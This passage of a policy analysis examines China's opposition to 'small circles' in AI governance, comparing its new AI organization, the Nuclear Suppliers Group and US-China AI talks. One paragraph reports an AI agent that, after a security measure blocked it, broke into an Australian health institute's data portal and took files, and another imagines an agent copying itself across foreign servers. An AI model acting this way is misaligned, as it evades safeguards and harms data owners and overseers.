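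The agreement has a council of all members make decisions. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, Article 7 requires two-thirds of the members to be present for the council to do business. The council tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision.

With 38 members, a quorum would be 26, and 18 votes would be enough to pass a decision if all 26 voted. China therefore has no veto under this article, which is a real concession by a founder and host. It may not need one in practice, because many members depend on Chinese loans, equipment or training, and the organization's staff will work in Shanghai. SESEC leaves open whether the structure will produce real pluralism or lead members to adopt Chinese standards.

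None of this has been tested yet. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November 2026, and Guo said three days later that China had taken the lead in ratifying it. The organization was still being set up, but its rules show what Chinese officials regard as the opposite of a small circle: any state can sign, members can belong to rival groups, and no single member can block the rest. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China has belonged to for more than twenty years, has none of these features.

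### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In 1975 seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and under what conditions. Those meetings led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments.

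It keeps two lists, one of items made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment, and one of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses. Members agree not to sell items on the first list to a country without recognized nuclear-weapon status unless international inspectors can check all of that country's nuclear activities. For items on the second list, they judge the risk of each sale. The guidelines are not a treaty, and each government applies them through its own law.

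In the 1960s and 1970s, China denounced the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a way for the superpowers to protect their nuclear monopoly, a complaint similar to the one it now makes about AI. It joined the treaty in 1992, when it was already an established nuclear power and exporter, and joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2004. The group is the only one of the four main export-control regimes that China belongs to.

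The Nuclear Suppliers Group makes decisions by consensus, including decisions on new members. Any member could therefore have blocked China from joining in 2004, and some American legislators wanted the United States to do so because of Chinese reactor sales to Pakistan. Since joining, China has also been able to block applicants.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, with strong American support. When the members met in Seoul that June, China led the opposition. Wang Qun, the head of arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, told reporters that applicants had to be party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that the international community had made this rule, not China. India has never signed the treaty, and would have to give up its nuclear weapons to join, because the treaty reserves nuclear-weapon status for countries that tested a device before 1967. China's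 condition therefore amounted to a permanent bar.

China later proposed that members first agree on a formula for all countries outside the treaty, without favouring any of them, and only then consider individual applications. Pakistan, China's close partner and also outside the treaty, had applied a week after India. The members have not agreed on a formula, and India is still not a member.

Indian officials had decent answers to the Chinese argument. The group's published criteria treat adherence to the treaty, or to an equivalent agreement, as a factor for members to consider, not an absolute condition. France took part in the group for years before it joined the treaty in 1992. In 2008 the members, including China, exempted India from the rule on inspections so that it could buy reactors and fuel for civilian use. In return, India had agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities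 and accept wider inspections of the civilian ones.

Many observers think China's real reasons were its rivalry with India and its friendship with Pakistan. The consensus rule makes this somewhat more plausible, because India, if admitted alone, could have kept Pakistan out permanently. China's own exports also weaken its claim to be guarding the treaty. After 2004 it agreed to build more reactors in Pakistan, although inspectors could not check all of Pakistan's facilities. China argued that promises made before it joined the group covered these reactors. Several members doubted this but could not stop the sales.

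However, other countries also had doubts about India, and China has kept the same condition for a decade. Its two-step proposal would also have applied to Pakistan. China's concern about the treaty was probably sincere as well as convenient.

Whatever its motives, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a closed group of suppliers of a dangerous technology, accepted rules that older members had written, and then defended an entry condition against India, a country of more than a billion people. India might well call the group exclusive, but China has not. China's conduct is very hard to reconcile with the reading that it opposes closed membership itself. It is easier to reconcile with the reading that China opposes groups that obstruct other countries' access to technology, because China went along with the 2008 exemption that let India import civilian nuclear technology and has since denied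 India only a seat.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

When Wang said that China had not invented the suppliers' group's entry condition, he could point to a treaty that about 190 states had joined. The suppliers could also present their guidelines as a way of carrying out that treaty. No comparable treaty exists for AI, so governments that formed a supplier regime for advanced chips or dangerous models would have to write the entry condition themselves.

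China also joined the group late, 29 years after the first London meeting, when the rules were settled and it had to decide whether to accept them. A club on frontier AI would probably need China at the start to help write the rules, so China's behaviour as a late entrant is only a rough guide to how it would act as a founder.

A larger difference is that outsiders need AI more than they need nuclear technology. Many governments now think their economic growth depends on AI, which they expect to use in farming, medicine, schools and factories, whereas few ever thought it depended on enriching uranium. Only about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and the rest can generate electricity from coal, gas, water or sunlight, but the advanced chips used for AI have no equally good substitute. Developing countries did still claim a right to nuclear energy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty calls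 that right "inalienable", the same word that China used in 2023 for the right to digital technology. Some developing countries also resented the suppliers' group as a cartel.

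## Talks between China and the United States alone

An AI arrangement between China and the United States alone excludes every other country, so it is as small a circle as any that China could join. The two governments have been working on one since 2024, with a long interruption. Mao condemned small circles on 16 November 2026, three days before a scheduled meeting between the two presidents that had AI on its agenda.

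### Geneva, Lima and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered AI's risks and global governance, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), the text of a Chinese state television programme. White House and State Department officials met a delegation led by the head of North American affairs at China's foreign ministry.

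Neither side announced an agreement in Geneva. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance. It apparently considered talks between two countries compatible with that position. The two sides did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

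At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed on the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments published both points in much the same words. The United States, Britain and France had already made the nuclear commitment in 2022, so only China's was new.

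Neither government gave up much by making the commitment, since it provides no means of checking and neither seemed about to let software make a launch decision. But the two powers did limit their own conduct without consulting anyone else, which is roughly what one would expect China to accept under the obstruction reading. The American account, however, described the two leaders' exchange on AI as building partly on their support for each other's resolutions in the General Assembly.

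The talks lapsed after Donald Trump returned to office. They resumed when Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and the two presidents agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said during the visit that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. In an interview reported in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he added that the United States could hold these talks because it was "in the lead".

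Chinese officials would hardly have given that reason, and it suggests that American interest in talking could fade if the lead shrank. Outside experts were also cautious. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* collected specialists' views on the "uncertain promise" of the new channels. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Shanghai, was more hopeful and said the visit had put AI on a more pragmatic footing.

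### The channel agreed in Washington

Economic officials handled much of the work that followed. He Yadong, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry, told reporters on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the latest round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only if the Geneva meeting is counted as part of a separate series. He said the dialogue came under the countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism.

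Three days earlier, Phoenix TV's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) had reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed to open a hotline for AI safety incidents. So the negotiators had apparently settled the main point before Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September.

Because trade officials have replaced diplomats, China can bring up chip controls in the same talks as AI, and either government can hold back cooperation on AI if the tariff negotiations go badly. But the trade officials meet often, which the Geneva delegations did not.

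After the visit, each government published a short list of outcomes. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list, in which AI is the seventh item. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the fact sheet's passage on AI, and the table compares that passage with the Chinese wording.

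| | Chinese text (English version) | American text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Status | The two sides "agree on the establishment" | The two countries "established" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" |
| Next exchange | "in November 2026" | "by November 2026" |
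| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| What counts as an incident | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who runs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| Role for other countries or the UN | None stated | None stated |

The two passages are so similar that the negotiators probably drafted them together. The American version says "by" where the Chinese version says "in", a small difference that would allow an earlier exchange to count. The White House claimed that the presidents had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese government continued to say "AI". The Trump administration uses its term for all kinds of AI, so the channel's scope is presumably the same in both versions.

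It is harder to tell what would count as an incident. The CCTV programme discussed two recent cases. In June 2026 a security measure blocked one of OpenAI's AI agents while it was collecting Australian medical data. The agent found its own way into a government health institute's data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server. In the other case, which CNN first reported, an American military intelligence system wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material, and forces had begun preparing to board it before an officer checked.

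A serious accident of either kind could cause alarm in Beijing, but neither text makes clear whether Washington would have to report it. The case of the ship is especially hard to classify because the Chinese list separately mentions a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces. An accident with military AI might therefore fall under that memorandum, the new channel or both.

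Wu (2026), in the Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

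Accounts conflict on whether the channel is working. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American think tank, told CCTV in early October that he understood it had begun operating. But on 10 November Bessent still described the two countries as *establishing* a direct channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent is better placed to know, and his account suggests that the channel was still at best partly in place.

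The November exchange is also hard to trace. Yonhap took the date to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case the exchange happened on time. If the governments meant a separate session of officials, no public report of one seems to have appeared by early December. A photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece published in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November, still listed the session as set for that month. Abiri proposed that the talks after that session cover what developers must do before they release a system.

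### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Bessent had set out Washington's aims for the dialogue in his 10 November speech to a New York group that promotes relations with China. The two sides would guard against shared risks and try to prevent misunderstandings. They also expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report carried by ChinaTechNews.

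The part about testing goes further than the September texts because governments that compare pre-release tests are discussing how to prevent incidents, while an incident channel carries warnings after one has happened. Comparing tests is close to the work of the American-led network of testing institutes, which China has never joined. However, Bessent was describing an expectation, and the Chinese government does not appear to have published a matching statement.

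Trump and Xi met for about an hour on the sidelines of the yearly summit of the 21 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) economies. It was their third meeting of 2026. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should "strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

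That sentence records a request by Xi. The account reports one agreement, to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but it attributes no remark on AI to Trump and mentions no new commitment on AI. Still, "coordination" goes further than an exchange of views, and Xi requested it from one other country without referring to the United Nations.

At the APEC leaders' meeting that day, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presented the two leaders' positions as contrasting approaches. The positions do contrast, but they are compatible, because Trump was rejecting worldwide rules and Xi was asking for coordination between two governments.

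Trump has also been wary of making commitments to China alone. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House summit while Trump resisted curbs.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a report from Shenzhen, stated that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and no official source for the phrase has come to light. The phrase does not appear in the Chinese account, and there seems to be no published American account that would confirm it. According to the same report, Trump said that he and Xi discussed superintelligence with great interest but did not discuss how to define it. The guardrails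 may be someone's summary of a friendly conversation, and it would be unwise to treat them as an agreement.

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If that is accurate, the agreement covers far more than the one reached in Lima, which was only about nuclear weapons. It may also be weaker, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, as when an officer approves a target list in ten seconds.

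Bessent was in a position to know, but he gave an oral account from one side. According to the Chinese statement, Xi called for human control of AI in general, and the statement does not mention a military agreement. China and the United States put the commitment in writing in Lima in 2024 and have not done so since, so that remains their firmest joint statement on military AI.

### How this fits with China's line on major countries

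On 5 June 2026, three weeks after Trump left Beijing, a reporter asked Mao about the global AI race. China had just agreed to a dialogue on AI with the United States. Mao answered that AI should not be owned by major countries, let alone dominated by contest and rivalry, according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026).

The dialogue does not strictly contradict Mao's answer. The first half of the answer is about ownership, and a warning system does not give either country ownership of anything. The second half is close to a recommendation of such talks, which are a reasonable way to reduce contest and rivalry. But Mao was also appealing to countries that fear the two largest AI powers will settle matters between themselves, and a private channel between those powers does little to reassure them.

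Chinese officials usually reconcile these talks with their opposition to exclusive blocs by saying that major countries have greater responsibilities. Xi told Trump in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 that the two countries could jointly shoulder their responsibility as major countries. On this view, the strongest powers owe the rest of the world good behaviour, which includes talking to each other. China applied the same idea to military AI in the 2023 Initiative, asking major countries in particular to be prudent with it.

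Beijing has long been careful to distinguish responsibility from joint rule, which is harder to defend. In 2009, Premier Wen Jiabao rejected American commentators' proposal for a "G2", a partnership of the two countries to manage world affairs. Trump revived the term just before the Busan meeting. Accepting it would hurt a government that presents itself as a leader of developing countries, even if its diplomats were flattered by it.

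State television was less careful. The CCTV programme of October 2026 introduced the Washington agreement by saying that, as outsiders widely believe, dialogue and rivalry between the "two AI powers" will decide humanity's fate in the digital age. It then compared the new channel to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison flatters China, and it comes from a period when the great powers managed world affairs and most countries had no say. The programme is not a statement of policy, but it gives some idea of how the talks look to a Chinese audience.

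After the Washington summit, Beijing described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as quoted in Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi said the presidents had agreed to make good use of their AI dialogue mechanisms and to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Neither government's list of outcomes includes the part about misuse.

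Wang also explained the word "respect", which matters for the complaint about ideological lines. In May, the White House fact sheet on the Beijing visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), based the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect" in front of that phrase. Wang said this includes respecting each country's choice of social system. If Washington accepts that, a bilateral arrangement meets one of the conditions China sets in the 2023 Initiative, because it does not sort countries by ideology. However, the White House has not clearly adopted Wang's explanation.

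Reporting results to the United Nations could soften the exclusion of other countries. The September texts do not provide for this, and the incident channel would be of little use if every warning had to go to the UN first. Annual summaries for the Global Dialogue would be easier. China would give up little by suggesting them, and could then describe the bilateral talks as a contribution to the main channel, the UN.

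### What the arrangement costs other countries

The talks add to the evidence against the closed-membership reading, because Xi agreed to the channel and asked for closer coordination two months later. A defender of the reading could fairly reply that two governments talking to each other are not a "group" in the Chinese sense. But then the objection to small circles could not cover any AI arrangement between China and the United States, which is a large exception because the two countries make most of the frontier models.

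The talks are much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a club that restricted outsiders. An incident channel excludes Brazil and Indonesia from a conversation, but both can buy, build and use the same AI as before. Even the commitments on nuclear weapons and military decisions bind only the two countries that made them. China has therefore not had to choose between cooperating with Washington and defending other countries' equal right to develop AI.

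Countries left out of the talks may still be harmed. The break-in at the Australian institute involved an American company's agent and an Australian victim. Suppose a similar agent had copied itself onto servers in several countries, and Washington had warned Beijing first. China could have protected its networks while Australia waited to hear through its own contacts. Australia would have lost nothing it had before the US-China channel existed, but a later warning can mean more damage.

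Xi's unanswered requests also don't show how much China would give up. Trump had already shown that he did not want many new commitments when Xi asked him for coordination, so Xi could appear responsible with little risk of having to restrain Chinese companies. A country that believes it is behind also has a reason to favour limits on the country ahead. The requests may still be sincere, since Chinese officials have some of the same reasons as anyone else to fear losing control of powerful AI systems.

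Of the subjects the two governments have mentioned so far, misuse is the most likely to affect other countries. Preventing it could mean restricting access to certain models, whereas sharing test methods need not restrict anyone. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models, and developers in poorer countries rely on them because they are free to download. If Beijing and Washington agreed to stop companies from publishing the most dangerous models, those developers would be subject to a rule they had no part in writing, like the countries outside the imagined group of six. There is no public sign that the two governments have discussed such a rule. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

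## Fixed principle or bargaining position: the arguments

Since 2022, a government that opposed exclusive groups on principle could have said much the same things about AI as one that only resented being left out of them. The competing views can be told apart only if each predicts something that the others do not.

### Three views and what they predict

On the first view, China's opposition is a *fixed principle*. China would object to a closed AI club whoever belonged to it. If the members offered China a founding seat, it would refuse, or accept only if every other country could join too. Relief from chip controls would not change its answer.

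On the second view, China's opposition is a *bargaining position*. Officials complain about closed groups to put pressure on those China cannot join and to get more in return for its cooperation. China would drop the complaint if it were offered a good enough position in such a group, or enough chips, even if the group then held other countries back.

The third view is that China has a *conditional principle*. It firmly opposes groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and would still oppose them if it were a member, but it is flexible about small groups that deal with risk. This goes further than the obstruction reading, which is only about what the official words mean, because it also holds that China would stand by those words when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

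Two hypothetical offers would distinguish the three views. In the first, the leading AI states ask China to help found a group that limits only its members' own models. China would refuse if its opposition were a fixed principle, but could accept on either of the other views. In the second, the group also denies advanced chips to everyone else. China would accept that only if its opposition were a bargaining position. Nobody has made China either offer, so the arguments for each view rely on less direct evidence.

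### The argument for a fixed principle

1. *Chinese officials have made the same objection since 2022.* They kept making it through a change of American president and several changes in American chip policy. In December 2024, five months after the Shanghai Declaration left out exclusive groups, China's ambassador to the United Nations, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that China firmly opposed "small circles" targeting specific nations. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, quote the speech. But American chip controls were in force throughout this period, so officials have never had to decide whether to go on objecting without that grievance. Fu's wording is also narrower than a general principle, because it does not cover a group that targets nobody.

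2. *The objection follows from the equality of states, which China defended long before AI.* The United Nations Charter lists sovereign equality first among its principles. The People's Republic also knows exclusion at first hand, having spent 22 years outside the organization before the General Assembly voted it in, against American opposition, in 1971. In September 2024 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a meeting on AI that the world has only one system and one set of rules, with the United Nations at its core. However, China accepts inequality between states when it benefits. On 19 November 2026, three days after Mao condemned small circles, Xi issued a joint declaration with Trump and Vladimir Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three commit themselves, as permanent members of the Security Council, to reforming the United Nations. The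 Charter gives permanent members a special role, so this is perhaps a recognized exception. But they also planned to increase the supply of refined petroleum "for the benefit of all nations", a task the Charter gives to nobody.

3. *A reversal would cost China support among developing countries.* China has told these countries for years that a few rich states want to keep AI for themselves, and 38 governments have joined its new AI organization. Helping to run a closed club would look like a betrayal. Yet many of those governments may have joined for practical reasons. Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that the body's attraction lies in the AI capabilities it could offer members. If so, China could keep much of its support by continuing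 to supply training and cheap models, whatever clubs it joined.

4. *A government with these reasons would refuse a founding seat.* This does not follow from the other three premises, which show only that China has good reasons to keep objecting in public. It could take the seat and explain it as the special responsibility of a major country, as it does with its talks with Washington.

Among Chinese scholars, Cai comes closest to the first view. Cai regards China's AI documents as a coherent whole and points out that they do not limit cooperation to "membership". In Cai's account, China wants broad participation because separate groups with separate rules would fragment AI governance, and only the United Nations has the standing to prevent that. Cai also writes that China has long lagged in building international mechanisms and has no rule-making communities comparable to NATO or the Quad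 (the United States, Japan, India and Australia). Cai does not connect the two points, but a country with few exclusive groups of its own gives up little by opposing them.

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, attributes a different principle to China. He told CEIAS that China's multilateralism rests on "cyber sovereignty as a norm", meaning that each state controls its own networks and information without outside interference. If Caster is right, China would resist any AI body, large or small, that examined its censorship or surveillance, but a small club that left those alone would not violate the norm. His account is therefore good evidence that China holds some principle firmly, but weaker evidence that it firmly objects to exclusive groups.

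Analysts in CNA's *Xi Jinping warns of 'new historical injustice' in AI* (2026) trace Xi's July 2026 warning to a long-standing Chinese narrative about the costs of falling behind in earlier technological revolutions. That would explain why the complaint has lasted, but a government afraid of falling behind cares most about its own access to AI and might well accept an exclusive bloc that secured it.

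### The argument for a bargaining position

1. *The language gets louder when others leave China out.* In June 2026 leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in France without inviting China. The Next Web (2026) reports that they discussed giving "trusted partners" access to leading American models. As the summit ended, a senior Chinese economic official criticized "closed, exclusive and monopolistic approaches", according to Quartz (2026). But the official was speaking at the launch of a white paper, which the government had presumably prepared well before. Exclusion has also passed without official complaint on other occasions, such as the second day at Bletchley and the founding of the network of AI safety institutes. Another example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic released only to selected organizations. A contributor to ChinaFile's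 *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) writes that Chinese officials sought access without success, and that Beijing's official reaction was muted.

2. *It softens in texts that need foreign assent.* The two Shanghai conference texts are the main examples. A Fudan University report for the 2026 Shanghai conference, Yao Xu and colleagues' *全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026) ("Trends in Global AI Governance"), contains a smaller one, apparently by accident. It includes two versions of one passage. In the first, the United States and its allies are using a "blockade", and technological "small circles" that shut China out are hardening. In the second, "blockade" has become "management", and the circles are no longer small. Someone seems to have toned the passage down and forgotten to delete the original. This is amusing, but it shows only that Chinese writers adjust their tone, not that they would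 give up the view. Xi's keynote at the same conference was also mild, and he needed nobody's assent.

3. *China has joined selective bodies.* They include BRICS, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the bilateral talks with Washington. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes both leading AI powers as selective and reluctant multilateralists. It also finds that the restricted initiatives led by middle powers such as Britain and South Korea tend to be open to China. However, none of the bodies China joined stops other countries from developing AI. The suppliers' group does restrict access to a technology, but a widely accepted treaty stands behind it. China's membership is strong evidence against a general dislike of closed groups, and says much less about whether it would help obstruct others.

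4. *China's real complaint is about its own position, so it would stop if that position improved.* There has been a small test of this. The Trump administration loosened its restrictions on selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, and Chinese officials went on condemning small circles. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, Bessent called the H200 Nvidia's second-tier chip and the most advanced one China could buy with a licence. He also said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. A defender of the bargaining view can therefore reply that the price was too low, which is fair. But if every failed offer was simply too low, no evidence could count against the view, so its defenders ought to say roughly what would be enough.

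Arindrajit Basu, a doctoral researcher at Leiden University, argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that China wants global AI rules to reflect its own system of state control, and that it supports talks under the United Nations because it increasingly believes it can control that body. Basu expects China to use its new organization to agree on positions with friendly governments before United Nations meetings.

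Basu compares this with internet governance. From the 1990s American diplomats promoted a lightly regulated internet with a role for companies and civil society. China could not change those norms, so it had to accept them and turned to exporting networks and equipment instead. Now that Washington has withdrawn from much of this diplomacy, China has a chance to shape the rules directly. That history suggests that China adapts its diplomacy to its strength, which fits the bargaining view. It also suggests that China can go on disliking arrangements it has lived with for years.

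Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official now at a Beijing think tank, describes a bargaining habit that fits this view. In AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), he says Beijing has learned not to keep its promises all at once and will proceed "step by step". Holding something back gives it leverage if Washington becomes tougher. Kuo Yu-jen, of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan, says more critically that Xi's aim was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thinks China has already gained from this, partly through an easing of the technology embargo.

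All three were discussing China's dealings with Trump more broadly, including soybeans, rare earths and the trade truce. None claimed that China would trade away the small circles language. If Shen is right about the method, though, China would be unlikely to drop the objection all at once. It might first stop applying the phrase to one group, then see what Washington offered next.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło ask whether China genuinely prefers the United Nations or chooses it as a favourable venue, and they leave the question open. They coded 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave at the UN in 2024 and 2025. AI appeared alongside development in 165 passages but alongside criticism of hegemony or the West in only seven, or eight when mentions of the United States are included.

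These figures suggest that the accusation is a small part of what Chinese diplomats say about AI in a forum where they have a seat. The bargaining view would predict this, but diplomats might also talk this way if they mainly wanted to offer training and infrastructure. Because every speech in the study was given at the United Nations, the study cannot show whether Chinese diplomats are angrier about groups that exclude them.

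### The argument for a conditional principle

1. *In its most authoritative text, China opposes groups formed to obstruct others.* This is the purpose clause of the 2023 Initiative, and Fu's phrase about targeting specific nations limits the objection in a similar way. The weakness is that the clause depends on the English version, while spokespeople often leave it out. Fu also told the Security Council that China opposed a few countries imposing their rules on others. A club on AI risk might do that without obstructing anyone, if its limits became the standard that other countries had to meet.

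2. *Chinese officials treat safety as a separate subject, on which they want cooperation.* The Initiative deals with risk testing, misuse by terrorists and human control in different passages from its complaint about groups. The Carnegie Endowment noted in June 2025 that China had begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most capable models. But officials have connected the two subjects when it suited them. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, report that a Chinese delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that American export controls undermined the prospects for cooperation on AI. According to a ChinaFile contributor, critics expect Beijing to use AI talks mainly to raise the same complaint.

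3. *China's conduct fits the distinction.* It has joined small groups that discuss risk and protested loudly when other governments withheld technology. The case of Mythos fits poorly, since Anthropic was withholding technology and officials said little, although this was a company's choice and not an agreement between governments. It is also possible that China joined the groups on risk because they asked little of it, since it declined the more detailed Seoul texts.

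4. *China would therefore oppose obstruction even from inside a club.* Nothing in the record tests this. There is also a difficulty with the word "obstruction", because members of a club could describe almost any refusal to share as preventing misuse. If China accepted every such description, the conditional principle would restrain it no more than a bargaining position would. The view makes a real prediction only if the exception for dangerous technology stays narrow.

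Events in Shenzhen give some support to the second premise. Xi asked Trump for coordination on AI safety on the day a new American chip rule took effect. If China had made cooperation on risk depend on chips, that would have been an obvious day to refuse it. Bessent also told CNBC that the understanding on human involvement in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition", though this is only the American description of the deal.

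As early as 2023, Huang distinguished three strands of Chinese policy: access to AI, national sovereignty and security. He regarded the first two as core interests and expected conflict with the West over them, but thought democracies could work with China on security, much as they do on climate and nuclear weapons. He noticed that the English text of the Initiative used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had used "safety", although the Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both. Huang thought the change might reflect a move towards practical policy, but it might equally be a translator's choice.

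Roberts and colleagues suggest that an agreement between China, the European Union and the United States may be enough to reduce the main risks, because so few places can develop and regulate advanced AI. They set aside legitimacy, which is the basis of China's objection. They also doubt that the three could agree on policy, and would rather strengthen existing institutions. Their article therefore gives more support to the idea that a small group could reduce risk than to the idea that China would join one.

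The Chinese evidence for the conditional view includes reports in which two think tanks condemned small circles and also proposed small arrangements. Lu Chuanying and colleagues at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies did both in *建构人工智能发展的国际规则* ("Constructing International Rules for the Development of AI", October 2023). They accused some countries of trying to turn the consensus of their own small circle into rules for the world, and they suspected that Britain's upcoming AI summit was a cover for joint British and American leadership.

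The same authors wanted China to set up separate dialogues on AI safety and stability with the United States and Britain, to find common ground and prevent misjudgement. They also recommended working through the United Nations, speaking for developing countries and seeking a leading role in writing the rules, and evidently saw no contradiction between the two approaches. A month later, China attended the summit they distrusted and signed its declaration.

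Yao and colleagues went further in July 2026. They recommended starting with narrow areas and building shared testing methods and clear lines of responsibility, to form a stable "core governance circle" (*hexin zhili quan*) whose example would spread. The character for "circle", *quan*, also appears in *xiao quanzi*. They also proposed using "small cooperation" on technical standards as a step toward larger mechanisms.

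Their list of intolerable risks includes highly autonomous systems getting out of control, misjudgement by autonomous weapons, and AI attacks on power grids and financial systems. They wanted firm red lines on these risks, while countries would keep more freedom elsewhere. They still called the United Nations the main channel and wanted developing countries to take part. They did not propose withholding technology from anyone, so their circle resembles the first invented offer much more than the second.

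Neither think tank speaks for the government, although the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies belongs to the city government. Their reports show that experts in China can publish recommendations for small groups on risk while keeping the official language. Similarly, *AI for good* (2026), published by the party's People's Daily Online, welcomes the planned government talks with the United States and cites experts who call AI a shared asset of humanity.

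### The interests behind the stance

Accounts of China's motives repeatedly cite three interests. Each explains part of the stance, but they are not all best served by the same kind of forum.

The first is voting strength. China would have few allies at a summit of rich democracies, but in the General Assembly Tuvalu's vote counts as much as that of the United States. Even important questions need only two-thirds of the members voting, or 129 if all 193 vote. China counted 143 co-sponsors for its resolution on AI capacity-building. Basu adds that China and Zambia chair a group of friends on the same subject that includes 80 countries and United Nations bodies.

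But China has less control than these figures suggest. Governments co-sponsored a resolution that offered them help and took nothing from them, and many would not follow China on a question that divided it from Washington. The 38 members of China's own AI organization make up about a fifth of the Assembly. Basu also finds that developing countries use Chinese technology selectively and have not adopted Beijing's view of governance as a whole. Support has grown since he wrote this, two months before governments signed the organization's founding agreement. But the organization imposes few obligations, and joining it does not mean a government will vote with China.

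The second interest is in consensus rules, which let one determined government block a decision. *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive*, a sceptical Australian commentary in The Strategist, reports that Xi called for a consensus-based framework in July 2026. A power that expects others to write rules against it has good reason to want a veto. Governments often choose to adopt General Assembly resolutions by consensus, but none has a veto there, so the United States could not stop the Assembly from appointing its scientific panel.

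Some Chinese experts are also unhappy with decision-making by consensus. Yao and colleagues call it a serious institutional obstacle in the talks on autonomous weapons, where a few objections have prevented a binding result for more than a decade. In its own AI organization, China accepted a rule that lets two-thirds of the voting members overrule it.

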